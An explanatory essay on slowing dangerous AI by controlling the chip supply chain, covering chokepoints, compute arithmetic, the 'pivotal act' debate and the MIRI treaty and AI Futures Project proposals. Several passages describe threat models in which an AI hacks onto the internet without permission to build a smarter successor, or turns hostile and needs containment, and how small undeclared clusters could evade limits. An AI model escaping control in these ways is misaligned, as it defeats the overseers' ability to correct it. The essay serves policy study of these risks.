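# Controlling the AI chip supply chain with technology short of AGI in order to buy time

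## The idea, the chips and the supply chain

Controlling the supply of artificial intelligence (AI) chips is a proposed way to slow the development of dangerous AI. The most capable AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. Advocates want governments to use that dependence by registering the chips, checking where they are, building limits into them and inspecting the data centres that house them. These measures rely on technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. They would delay AGI, or the more powerful systems that might follow it, giving researchers and governments time to learn how to make such systems safe.

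*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that limits on computation would give humanity "valuable time and crucial control over the process". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, makes the more cautious argument that governments that see no need to restrain AI today may want to later, but could lose the ability before they decide to use it. Proposals differ over what to restrict, but nearly all start with the same hardware.

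### Computing power and how to count it

In AI, "compute" means processing power. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and making and using a model both consist of arithmetic on them. A single addition or multiplication of real numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers measure the size of a job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates of 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for its successor GPT-4, about 9,000 times as many.

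Training adjusts a model's weights over vast amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished weights to answer a request. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Serving many users at once takes far more. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. "Reasoning" models have also made the distinction between training and inference less clear, because they give better answers when they run for longer.

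A short calculation shows why training needs so many chips. Nvidia's H100, which the company released in 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in training. Take a run of 10^27 FLOP, the starting point for the cap that Keep the Future Human proposes:

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 seconds, or about 80,000 years.

A developer would need about 290,000 H100s working together to finish in 100 days. By the same calculation, training GPT-4 would take about 1,700 years on one H100, or 100 days on about 6,000.

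Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPU v7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure. Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were in operation.

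### One chip, from design to user

An AI chip begins as a design, most often at Nvidia in California. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra families supplied about half the peak computing power of all AI chips sold, according to Epoch AI figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. The other large designers outside China are Google, Amazon and AMD, which are also American. Google works with Broadcom on its chips, and Amazon works with Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. All four designers outsource their manufacturing.

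The factory that makes the chip depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inside each machine, a laser vaporises droplets of tin, which give off extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light that prints the finest patterns onto a silicon wafer. ASML has 100% of the market for EUV machines and about 83% of the market for all lithography (chip-printing) machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, and a current standard model costs roughly $180 million. The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* (2026) reports that ASML plans to build at least 60 standard ones in 2026. ASML has chokepoints of its own, since it depends on Zeiss for the optics and Trumpf for the lasers.

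The machines do most of their AI-related work in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures include simple chips for cars and appliances. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the advanced processes used to make AI chips.

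The finished piece of silicon, the logic die, can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data at very high speed. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory HBM is built from, Samsung had 38% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). SK hynix led in the previous generation of HBM, but an analyst in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) expects Samsung to take the largest share in 2027.

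TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC controls essentially all capacity for the packaging method that the leading chips use. In Epoch's supply model, the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before.

Any of these stages could serve as a point of control, but the side effects would differ. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones, laptops and networking equipment use much of the rest. A restriction on packaging or HBM would therefore affect AI almost exclusively, while one on advanced wafers would affect a much larger industry. Memory is also already in the shortest supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the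 AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027.

After packaging, the chip goes into a server, typically with several others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a system of eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and that a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The servers go into data centres, and a typical AI data centre now holds around 100,000 H100-equivalents. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to Epoch AI estimates in *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026). Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up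 from 63% in early 2024.

China's holdings are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, which would be about a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million, including smuggled chips and capacity rented from Western clouds. A second ChinaTalk estimate worked backwards from demand and reached 2.8 million, but it relies on a guess that a fifth of China's chips are in use at any moment. These sources count slightly different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that no one should expect to know exactly how much computing power a rival has.

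The last link in the supply chain is the developer who uses the chips, often by renting them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Controlling the leading developers' compute would therefore largely mean dealing with the cloud companies that rent it to them. In December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates, followed by Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI. Together the five used about 6.1 million, well under half of the AI computing capacity running at the time.

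The supply chain may not stay this narrow. SMIC has made fairly advanced chips without EUV machines by printing patterns in many passes with older equipment, but this method needs up to 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine. Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* (2026) reports that China also had a working EUV prototype by late 2025 and aims to make functioning chips with it in 2028. ASML needed more than thirteen years to go from a working prototype to profitable production, even with access to every supplier in the world. This suggests that ASML's monopoly on EUV machines has years left. However, the same article notes that export restrictions cut ASML's income and give Beijing more reason to fund a competitor.

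### Four reasons to act on compute, and their limits

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. The case for controlling chips rather than the other inputs rests on four properties of compute, which Sastry and colleagues and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describe in similar terms.

Developers need compute to build capable AI systems. The amount they used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and more compute has reliably brought more capability. But better algorithms steadily lower the compute that a given capability requires. A developer can also save compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. *Beyond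 Training* (2026) adds that a developer can reach leading capabilities without additional training by using more compute for inference. Barnett responds that if dangerous inference takes a great deal of compute, it may only be feasible on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

Large amounts of compute are also detectable, because they need power, cooling and buildings the size of several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. An owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, although as of 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing, which is harder to determine.

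Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep everyone else from using it, and two people cannot use the same processing power at once. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another, which is why the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Smuggling weakens exclusion, and so does renting computing capacity in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board singles out. The biggest limit is that exclusion works far better against making a dangerous model than against using one. The weights of the top openly available models fill about a terabyte, Barnett notes, and a thief or a customer can copy them onto a few chips that no inspector is watching.

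Finally, compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can do this for talent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this to keep rules narrow. It addresses the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves smaller users alone. However, a count of operations is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it can mislead even as a measure of hardware. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the peak speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6 times, while their estimated capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) rose 4.6 times, because newer systems have more and faster memory. A rule written in H100-equivalents, which are based on peak speed, would have missed much of that growth. The estimates of agent capacity can also be inaccurate.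 In a test with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the throughput that Epoch had calculated for it.

### The time to be gained

Buying time here means making the first dangerous system arrive later than it would have without controls. Nobody can measure the delay exactly, because nobody will observe when the system would have arrived otherwise. This aim is more modest than a "pivotal act", the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an action that changes the strategic situation enough to stop others from building AI that destroys the world. Delay has no value unless people use it. Advocates want to use it for research on how to keep advanced AI under control, and to establish regulators and international agreements strong enough to decide what may be built. Keep the Future Human concedes that compute caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper,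 so the time would have to be used while the caps still hold.

How much time there is without such controls depends on when AGI would arrive. In December 2026 AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they are already changing mathematics, physics and cybersecurity. Forecasts of AGI differ widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, Digg reported in November 2026. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal in October. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and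 a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Which tools are worth discussing depends on these dates. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts' estimates of how long it will take to get verification hardware that is useful between rival states range from two years to never. On Legg's forecast, even hardware that took only two years would probably come too late, and governments would have to work with chip records, inspectors, whistleblowers and devices they can attach to existing machines. On Erdil's median forecast, there is time to design new chips and replace most of the old ones.

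## Can technology short of AGI be enough?

Chip controls could arrive in time and still be too weak to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the best-known argument for this kind of pessimism. He holds that only a very powerful AI could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that nobody knows how to make an AI that powerful safe. If that reasoning also applies to registries and inspectors, there is little point in having them.

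### The "weak act" argument

In a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky estimated that the first developers of AGI would have a lead of only three months to two years. After that, too many others would have AI that could destroy the world if someone turned up its power. A pivotal act is whatever the leaders do in the meantime to prevent this.

His usual example is building self-replicating machines of molecular size to melt every GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI). He does not propose doing this. Machines that had to find chips all over the planet without hurting anyone would be needlessly hard to make safe, and he says he has an easier act in mind, which he does not name. The example indicates how much power the job would take, though in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, he calls it a mild overestimate.

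A "pivotal weak act" would use an AI too weak to be dangerous whatever its aims, and would still stop every other developer. Yudkowsky says that no such act exists. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the first developer can destroy the world, five others can too.
2. A careful developer gains nothing by merely holding back. Somebody has to stop all the others.
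3. The others will resist, and they are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. If people could do the job unaided, they could do it today.
4. The job therefore needs an AI that can work out things people cannot. Such abilities carry over to other tasks, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.
5. An AI like that is dangerous unless its makers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. So nothing weak enough to be safe is strong enough to work.

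### How fast the danger spreads

The claim that "GPUs are everywhere" is truer of small clusters than of large ones. A training run of 10^27 FLOP needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and a handful of American companies own most of the world's AI compute. For now, few developers could follow the leader quickly, and governments know who most of them are. Yudkowsky is more concerned that ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's compute, will become able to build AGI. He grants in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by all the powerful actors would push the deadline back, but says it would not remove the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

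By Yudkowsky's standard, even destroying every chip factory would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild them within a generation, and by then better algorithms might run on the old chips. Advocates of chip controls mostly want that delay, so on this point the two sides disagree less about facts than about how much a delay is worth. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that for someone who expects catastrophe within six months to two years, ten more years would be five to twenty times as long to work on alignment.

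A commenter on the post *Pivotal acts means something specific* offered a sensible middle position, that six years of delay is enough if people have a second plan that will succeed in that time, but no fixed delay is enough without such a plan. Yudkowsky doubts that alignment research could be the second plan. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that a pause of a few years would not be enough to solve alignment, and that he would put his hope in enhancing human intelligence. That would probably require a much longer pause.

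### One act or many

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided in his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. None of this requires stopping everyone at once. In the discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a critic of the term compared AI safety to nuclear power plant safety, where engineers rely on many layers of defence and seldom on one heroic intervention.

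Defenders of the concept reply that many plans that sound helpful may, even together, never bring the world out of the "acute risk period", when any one of many actors could cause a global catastrophe with AI. It is fair to judge chip controls by whether they would end this period. A chip registry, for example, does not by itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model. It is useful only with a rule about what people may train, a way to check compliance, and a penalty for violations.

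Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, made the fullest case for spreading the work over many actors, in two essays from 2022. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that merely intending to shut down rivals by force does damage years before anyone could do it. A laboratory with this plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Staff leave and the plan becomes known. Other laboratories then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the laboratory ever becomes able to carry out the plan, its team will feel pressure to use its new power before rivals can defend themselves.

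Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, as long as AI developers aren't the ones planning it. He also finds a gap in the argument for unilateral action. Well before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything alone at the last minute.

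In his second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts that there are no pivotal weak acts, but argues that if it is unsafe for any single actor to change the world's course, many should share in changing it. He imagines an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any infrastructure where rogue AI appears to be running. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part. Chip control fits the idea of a pivotal process well, since chip designers, factories, cloud companies and governments would each do part of the work.

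Yudkowsky replied under the essay that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Any serious plan for chip controls has to answer similar questions. Another commenter, under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, thought the disagreement was political. In that commenter's view, people who favour pivotal acts generally believe that most institutions do not care about the danger and will not be persuaded, so it does not help them to hear that this is a job for the United Nations.

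Critch's claims about fear and racing are predictions, and he offers no data for them. Still, policy has moved toward the approach he favors. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* observes that pivotal acts have gone out of fashion, and that leading laboratories and governments think about non-proliferation and regulation instead. This shows which approach governments prefer, but it is much weaker evidence that the approach will work.

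### Factories and consent

Yudkowsky treats the lack of a way to stop everyone as a problem a better mind could solve. Other critics think the obstacle is a shortage of physical resources and political consent. An engineer who answered Critch's first essay estimated that thinking of a solution had been less than 1% of the effort in every hardware project they had worked on. Building GPU-melting machines would take new factories, custom equipment and many failed prototypes, and rivals would notice. Even standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took more than a year during it. The engineer compared the task to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers apparently had the resources of two states and detailed knowledge of the target, but they destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges,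 while a pivotal act has to reach all of its targets.

This objection suggests that the actors best placed to stop AI development are those that already have factories, police and courts, and that they don't need to wait for more capable AI. It doesn't show that the weak act would work, because a company that would struggle to carry out such a plan with AGI would do worse with less capable technology.

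Consent is harder to get. A ban on building AGI restricts what people may do, and several critics argue that no technology can turn such a political problem into a technical one. They are right that a chip cannot make a government want a limit, but it may make a limit easier to accept, because a government that can check whether its rivals are complying gives up less by agreeing.

In a written exchange later in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly estimated the political effort required. Ngo ranked past efforts by how much "competent power" the United States had applied to them, from the bans on chemical and biological weapons at the bottom, through climate change and the Apollo programme, to the two world wars at the top. In what he called "wild speculations", he guessed that the United States and China could keep every other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as the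 weapons bans took, and that a joint ban on AI above some level of autonomy would take about as much as the fight against climate change, on which he put US spending at more than $154 billion.

Yudkowsky thought the first estimate was completely false. He argued that AI is easier and more profitable to build than chemical or biological weapons, so stopping other countries would take an effort closer in scale to the First World War, with credible military threats against former allies. He thought only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to buy significant time, and he was sure that governments would never come near it.

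Neither man had much evidence on which to base his estimate, and they were partly estimating different things. Yudkowsky was considering closing existing GPU factories and banning existing clusters in many countries that profit from them. Most chip-control proposals would leave factories and data centres running and monitor the largest. These proposals should meet far less resistance, but they would also provide less certainty.

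### Acts, laws and treaties

Attempts to stop AI development face different obstacles depending on whether a company disables its rivals' hardware, a government regulates companies on its own territory, or a group of states agrees on a limit. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these attempts alike.

The weak act argument is strongest when applied to a company acting alone. Critch accepts it, and Christiano gives further reasons against unilateral action. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* points out that any laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers would also be strong enough to dictate a new world order. States would correctly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

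The argument does not hold for a government acting at home. It assumes that the opponents are about as strong as whoever tries to stop them, but a government is far stronger than the companies under its jurisdiction. It also excludes anything that people could "just go do" without waiting for AI, and governments can already register chips or close a data centre. American law could stop the recurring rival in *AGI Ruin*, Facebook AI Research, which destroys the world six months after a more careful developer holds back.

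A national law in the United States would cover most of the world's AI compute, but not the roughly one million or more H100-equivalents that Chinese companies hold. If those companies could link all of these chips for a single training run, they could complete 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Export controls slow the growth of that stock but don't remove it. A country that stopped alone would therefore delay AGI by little more than its lead over the next country, unless it could persuade or compel others to stop too.

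For an agreement among states, the argument fails for a different reason. The strongest parties would be limiting themselves, so nobody would have to overpower them. Yudkowsky objects that states will not agree, or not in time. He could well be right, but this is a forecast about politics and does not follow from how intelligence works. A safe AGI would not make such rules unnecessary either. In a discussion of *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, its author argues that the world will need regulation with or without aligned AGI, because plenty of unsafe actors would remain after the first safe system.

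### Useful AI that is not dangerous

Proposals for controlling AI chips rely mainly on law and ordinary engineering, but some would also use AI, for instance to help with inspections. For those proposals, it matters whether an AI with the useful abilities would also have dangerous ones.

In their conversation about the short lead, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on whether an AI could become superhuman at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the real world. Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though not certain, because a system might find proofs by memorising a great many shallow patterns and searching very widely. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could save the world, building that AI would become the obvious line of research, but he knew of no such theorem.

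David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad, has proposed an "open agency architecture" for ending the acute risk period. People would first write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, with help from AI, and keep it as intelligible to human experts as existing science is. They would then write down conditions that must always hold if humanity is to be safe. A powerful AI would search for a plan to end the acute risk period, and the operators would accept a plan only if it came with a proof that, within the model, it would very probably meet those conditions. Dalrymple argues that if one of his assumptions is false, the result will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe", because the operators will find out before they deploy anything.

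A proof about a model is reliable only if the model is accurate, and a very capable search will tend to find whatever the modellers left out. Dalrymple thinks good enough models are feasible. Critics also suspect that finding such a plan is essentially the same task as building and aligning an AGI. Dalrymple partly concedes this, since he expects the component that searches for plans to have "enough AGI" for the job. His architecture relies on checks to keep a strong AI within bounds, so even if it works, it will not be a weak act. He has since developed the idea into Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government's research agency ARIA.

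In 2021 Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many other white-collar jobs while still falling short of AGI. In a written exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky had no trouble imagining that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis "before the world ends", but said that such a proof had no path to pivotal impact. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI, and is consistent with both views.

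Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) differed more over science. In a further conversation, they debated how good an AI without much general intelligence could become at research, and Yudkowsky suspected that it would stay below even a person of very low ability. Today's models contribute new results in several fields. This supports Ngo's view, and also that of Christiano, who expected AI to become useful for work such as alignment research well before it became catastrophically dangerous. Alternatively, these models may have more general intelligence than the label "sub-AGI" suggests, which would be less reassuring.

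The label "short of AGI" is a poor guide to safety. One of the dangerous systems in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. That takes great skill with software, but not the full range of human intellectual abilities. A model that completes day-long programming tasks is closer to such a system than a theorem prover is, even if the model is hopeless at much else that people do.

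A chip registry or a device that times signals carries no such risk, because it has no abilities that could be misdirected. For tools that do contain AI, a commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggested granting only the permissions they need, as with phone apps. An AI that helps inspectors should be as weak as the job allows and unable to act on the machines it inspects.

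## Choosing what to restrict

Inspectors need a rule to enforce, and the published plans differ on what it should forbid. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would cap the size of training runs and ban much AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let the world's computing power grow but restrict what developers do with it. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wants governments to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would mainly keep chips away from dangerous owners. Much of this debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, which could follow soon after AGI if AI systems take over AI research.

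### Capping training and research

MIRI's plan takes the form of a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out article by article. It would stay in force until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. Its main limits are in FLOP:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
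- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and trains under supervision.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- For further training of models that existed before the treaty, called post-training, the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP.

To get approval, a developer would have to show officials all of its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and sign off. Officials could also halt a training run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

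Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took three times the allowed amount. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They therefore set the compute limits low enough that models built with 2025 methods seemed harmless, and left a margin for better methods. People could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty body could also exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

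Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also cap the speed of running a model at 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak 16-bit output of about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft has no general cap on running speed. Aguirre's caps would disrupt far less of the AI industry, but they leave less room for error if better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous.

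A FLOP limit does little if people can train in secret, so the treaty also covers hardware. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together on a job or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

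### How far 16 chips can get

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would need to reach the FLOP limits. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and suppose that the chips achieve half their peak speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days.

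Each tenfold increase in the limit takes ten times as long to reach. The last column below uses the slower rate of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, as in the earlier GPT-4 calculation.

| Limit | FLOP | At MIRI's assumed speed | At the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| Ceiling for post-training | 10^23 | 73 days | 6 months |
| Ceiling for new models | 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years |

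Scher and colleagues say that needing two years would make it "somewhat impractical" to train an illegal new model on undeclared chips. The restriction is weaker against post-training. Someone with an openly available model and a cluster just small enough to escape declaration could reach the ceiling in ten weeks and then continue past it. Scher and colleagues say the treaty body might have to lower the declaration threshold to eight H100-equivalents, which would double these times. They also warn that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

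Better algorithms would shorten the times as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes the small cluster two years to train with today's methods would take about eight months with next year's methods, and less than three months with those of the year after. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

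For this reason the treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across many sites, and improvements in AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work outright and monitor the rest. Funding, teaching, or publishing banned research would be illegal. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

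To enforce the research ban, governments would have to monitor people rather than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. The ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, but without it the FLOP limits would become less useful every year.

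The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and each would have a veto. Other countries would gain access to chips by joining the treaty, and members would not sell chips to countries that stayed out. Chipmaking could continue wherever inspectors could track the output.

The plan may also be getting out of date. Scher and colleagues put few controls on running existing models because, in August 2025, no model clearly seemed able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. That position is harder to defend now that models complete day-long programming tasks. Scher and colleagues had already warned that the longer governments waited, the more they would have to monitor inference as well as training.

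### Letting compute grow, under supervision

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about computing power. It lays out Plan A, a year-by-year scenario of what its writers think governments should do. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

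In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029 and pause the development of new models, though companies keep running existing ones. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, most other countries have joined by 2030. AI improves until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and stays there while researchers work on alignment. The limits loosen from 2040. Even under these limits, by 2035 AI does about 85% of all work and the economy roughly doubles every year.

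Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the arrangements for chips in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of newly made chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. They do not have to trust each other, because each can see what the other's chips are doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. A later post on the same blog, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the duties this creates:

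- Chip factories, buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections.
- Anyone who wants to resell chips needs permission.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they declared.
- Either government can eventually halt the chips remotely.

The post compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and admit inspectors. The comparison is fair for chips, whose main buyers are large companies, but it would fit MIRI's treaty much less well, because the treaty also tracks individual researchers when they change jobs.

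Under Plan A, the two governments agree on a maximum level of capability and raise it together, rather than setting a fixed FLOP ceiling. A capability limit is closer to what people worry about than a FLOP limit, but officials would have to recognise when a model is too capable. A critic of the plan imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about training data meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics then notice that the model also seems cleverer, although the standard benchmarks don't show it, and the paper is too vague for them to work out why. Regulators would face many such cases, often with a company or a foreign government insisting that nothing was wrong.

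The plans also differ on secrecy. Plan A makes all AI research public, so that companies gain less by racing for discoveries they can't keep to themselves, and it steers developers toward improving their models with more compute instead of better algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances, watched by officials from both countries. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know of such a method and could secretly use it. Neither approach would deal well with a sudden breakthrough, though secrecy would reduce the number of people who could exploit it and openness would at least ensure that everyone knew about it.

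Alexander's main reason for building towards superintelligence despite its dangers is that the deal may not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. A hidden project could also make progress on the estimated 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous models on far less hardware. He concludes that governments have a decade or two to get what they want from the agreement. In the scenario, very large numbers of expert-level AIs therefore spend that time working on alignment, inside data centres designed to contain them even if they turn out to be hostile.

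Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI systems as researchers in this way. They argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve the alignment problem and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The disagreement is about how AI will behave, so better inspections would not settle it.

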